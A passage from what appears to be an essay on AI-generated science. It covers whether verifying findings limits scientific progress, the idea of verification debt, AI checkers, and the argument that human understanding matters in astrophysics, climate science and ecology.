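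For the rainfall forecast, an AI scientist can test the emulator and report how much the result depends on the choice of climate models. A climate scientist has to judge which simulations are credible, and a water planner has to decide whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable for a new reservoir.

Waiting a few years for measurements would not help much. Suppose the world warms by 0.25°C in the next decade. At a decline of 5% per degree, average rainfall would fall by only about 1%. If summer rainfall typically varies by 20% from year to year, the average of ten summers has a standard error of about 6%, so the decline would be undetectable.

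The bird example takes the least computing but needs the most local knowledge. An AI scientist can run the alternative analyses by itself. But if it also blames insecticides in most of the simulations where hedge removal is the cause, its conclusion about the real birds deserves little trust.

Someone who knows the region has to suggest hedges as a possible cause. Ecologists could then compare districts where farmers sprayed heavily but kept their hedges. The most convincing test would be to pay randomly chosen groups of farms to stop spraying and count the birds for several summers. Until then, readers can accept that spraying and the decline occurred together but treat the cause as unknown.

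### Whether checking is the bottleneck

Many researchers now argue that checking results limits scientific progress more than producing ideas does. Cory-Wright makes this case in *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery* and adds that no single method can check claims in every field. The NeurIPS workshop announcement *AI for Science* describes the same problem for fields where the correct answer is expensive to obtain, delayed or unavailable. Ma argues that the effort of writing a plausible paper used to filter out much unreliable work, and that AI has weakened this filter without making checking similarly easy.

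This position is right only if new findings require more checking time than people have. Suppose 1,000 scientists each spend 100 hours a year on checking, and a careful check takes 20 hours. Together they can check 5,000 findings a year. If AI scientists produce 50,000, the scientists have only two hours for each. David Hogg considers a far more extreme case, in which AI systems eventually produce papers up to a billion times as fast as one person. Hogg gets this figure by multiplying a speed advantage of about 100,000 by roughly 10,000 copies running at once, but concedes that there may not be a billion good ideas a year.

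An unchecked finding that is wrong does little harm unless people rely on it. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) uses the term *verification debt* for the checking still needed before anyone can rely on a claim. The debt builds up when researchers use AI-generated results in later work before examining them properly.

Scientists could check a finding only when someone wants to use it, but David Hogg's account of the literature suggests a difficulty. Astrophysicists have a duty to cite relevant work and can't cite what they don't trust, so a flood of relevant papers would create checking work even if most had no other use. Journals could reduce this work by keeping unchecked AI findings in a separate, clearly labelled archive that authors have no duty to cite.

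The bottleneck is clearest for world errors. For run errors, the main obstacle is often that nobody has required AI scientists to submit their code, data and logs.

### Whether AI will relieve it

AI already does some of the checking that people used to do or skip. To remove the bottleneck, AI checkers would have to find errors that AI scientists miss, reject few sound findings, and need little human help to settle their objections. All three seem achievable for errors that show up in text, code or data files. Nie and colleagues deliberately used fairly weak models, so current ones could do better.

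Ma doubts that better AI will be enough, for two reasons. People who profit from publishing large numbers of papers can keep using unreliable systems even if better ones exist. Better generators also let one person produce many more papers, and even a better checker has to examine each one. The first argument is strong, although journals could respond by refusing papers without complete records. The second is weaker when a review costs a few cents, but it applies fully to claims that need a new observation, such as another merger, because better models don't make those events happen sooner.

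AI could still reduce the number of observations that scientists need by picking the most informative ones. White's standard for a discovery by an AI system also depends on new observations. The system has to analyse data whose patterns its operators do not know, and register its predictions before anyone reveals the answers. The operators also have to specify the follow-up observations in advance.

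### Results that nobody understands

Some astrophysicists object to AI-generated science even if every result is correct. David Hogg argues that astrophysicists do not work mainly to learn specific answers, since anyone who only wanted answers could earn more in finance and pay a team to find them. Nothing practical depends on whether the Universe is 13.77 or 13.79 billion years old. If machines did nearly all the research, people would stop becoming astrophysicists, because nobody can learn the subject just by reading about it. Hogg also opposes banning language models, because a ban would violate academic freedom and require constant policing.

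Natalie Hogg (2026) argues in *Agentic research is oxymoronic* that scientists can delegate computation but not interpretation. She reasons that they can check the result of a computation, but that an interpretation has no correct answer to compare it with, and anyone able to question it is already interpreting. This is persuasive for judgements about what a result means for the field, but too strong for causal explanations, which can make predictions that fail. For example, if hedge removal caused a decline in birds, the birds should recover where farmers replant hedges.

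Peiris (2026), in *Large language models are not the problem*, sees a danger when AI systems carry out whole projects and nobody follows the reasoning from question to conclusion, but does not object to AI tools that help astrophysicists think, write code or analyse data. Peiris suggests that authors should be able to explain and defend every analysis in their papers, whatever tools they used. This norm would also limit the number of papers to what people can understand.

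Rao (2026), in *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models*, is more optimistic. Rao thinks astrophysicists spend too much time producing papers, and that AI could take over this work so that they can do astrophysics. This argument depends on Rao's explicit assumption that AI can write papers but cannot do original astrophysics. A similar assumption already looks doubtful in mathematics, where an AI system that used Nie and colleagues' filter helped resolve three open conjectures.

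The objection succeeds only if human understanding is the main purpose of the science and people cannot gain enough of it by studying machine-produced results. The first condition is plausible for much of astrophysics. *More QCD Masterclass Lectures on Jet Physics and Machine Learning* (2026) makes a similar case for physics as a whole, which it compares to art history and literature. That first condition is less plausible for climate science and ecology, where a correct forecast or an effective conservation measure is valuable even if nobody fully understands it. David Hogg restricts the argument in the same way, basing it on the lack of practical uses for astrophysical results.

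Understanding is useful in all three fields because somebody has to judge assumptions, audit findings and think of causes that the data do not record. Peiris notes that scientists often develop this intuition by doing routine work. If AI takes over that work, fewer people may eventually be able to check it. Graduate students could gain some of the experience by redoing the analyses chosen for random audits. That would not be enough if David Hogg is right that astrophysicists also have to learn by making new measurements.
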